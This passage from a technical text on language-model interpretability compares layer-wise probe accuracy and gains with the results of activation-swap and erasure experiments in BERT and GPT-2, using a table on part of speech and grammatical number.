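Chauhan and colleagues also swapped in activations from a prompt with a different rule and counted how often the model's answer matched that rule. For "if" rules, matches in GPT-2 fell from about 50 percent in the first layer to 5 percent by layer 6, apparently because the model had passed on the relevant information by then. For "all" rules, matches never fell below about 40 percent in any of the models, which the researchers take as a sign that the models keep returning to the rule. But a swap at an earlier token in the last layer cannot affect an answer produced at the final token. If the rate is still 40 percent in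 that layer, it probably reflects how often the answers match without any swap.

### Agreement with peaks and gains

The erasure experiments on BERT allow the most direct comparison with probes.

| Property | Where probes can read it | Where erasure does harm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of a visible word | Every layer | Most at layer 11 | With neither |
| Part of speech of a hidden word | Accurately only near the top | Most around layer 3 and at layer 12 | Partly with the peak |
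| Number, at the noun | Every layer, almost perfectly | Up to layer 8 | With neither |
| Number, at the hidden verb | Increasingly up to layer 7, then almost perfectly | After about layer 9 | Gains match the transfer, high scores match the use |

In similar models, Kunz and Kuhlmann found the largest gains for the visible word in the first few layers, far below layer 11. At the noun, the probe scores vary too little across layers to indicate a location, although erasure shows clearly where the noun's role ends.

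Gains work best at the hidden verb, where number becomes readable over roughly the same layers in which BERT transfers it from the noun. Erasing number at the verb's position in those layers does little harm, probably because later layers can still bring it in from the noun. Testing erasure only at the verb would therefore have placed the task too late, and testing it only at the noun would not have shown where the information went.

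Outside BERT, results on two-step questions support the order in which answers first appear, but Biran and colleagues did not measure peaks or gains. Layer deletion and the large early gains both point to the first layer, though deleting a layer affects every task at once. Even the two interventions that Hase and colleagues compared pointed to different layers for the same fact.
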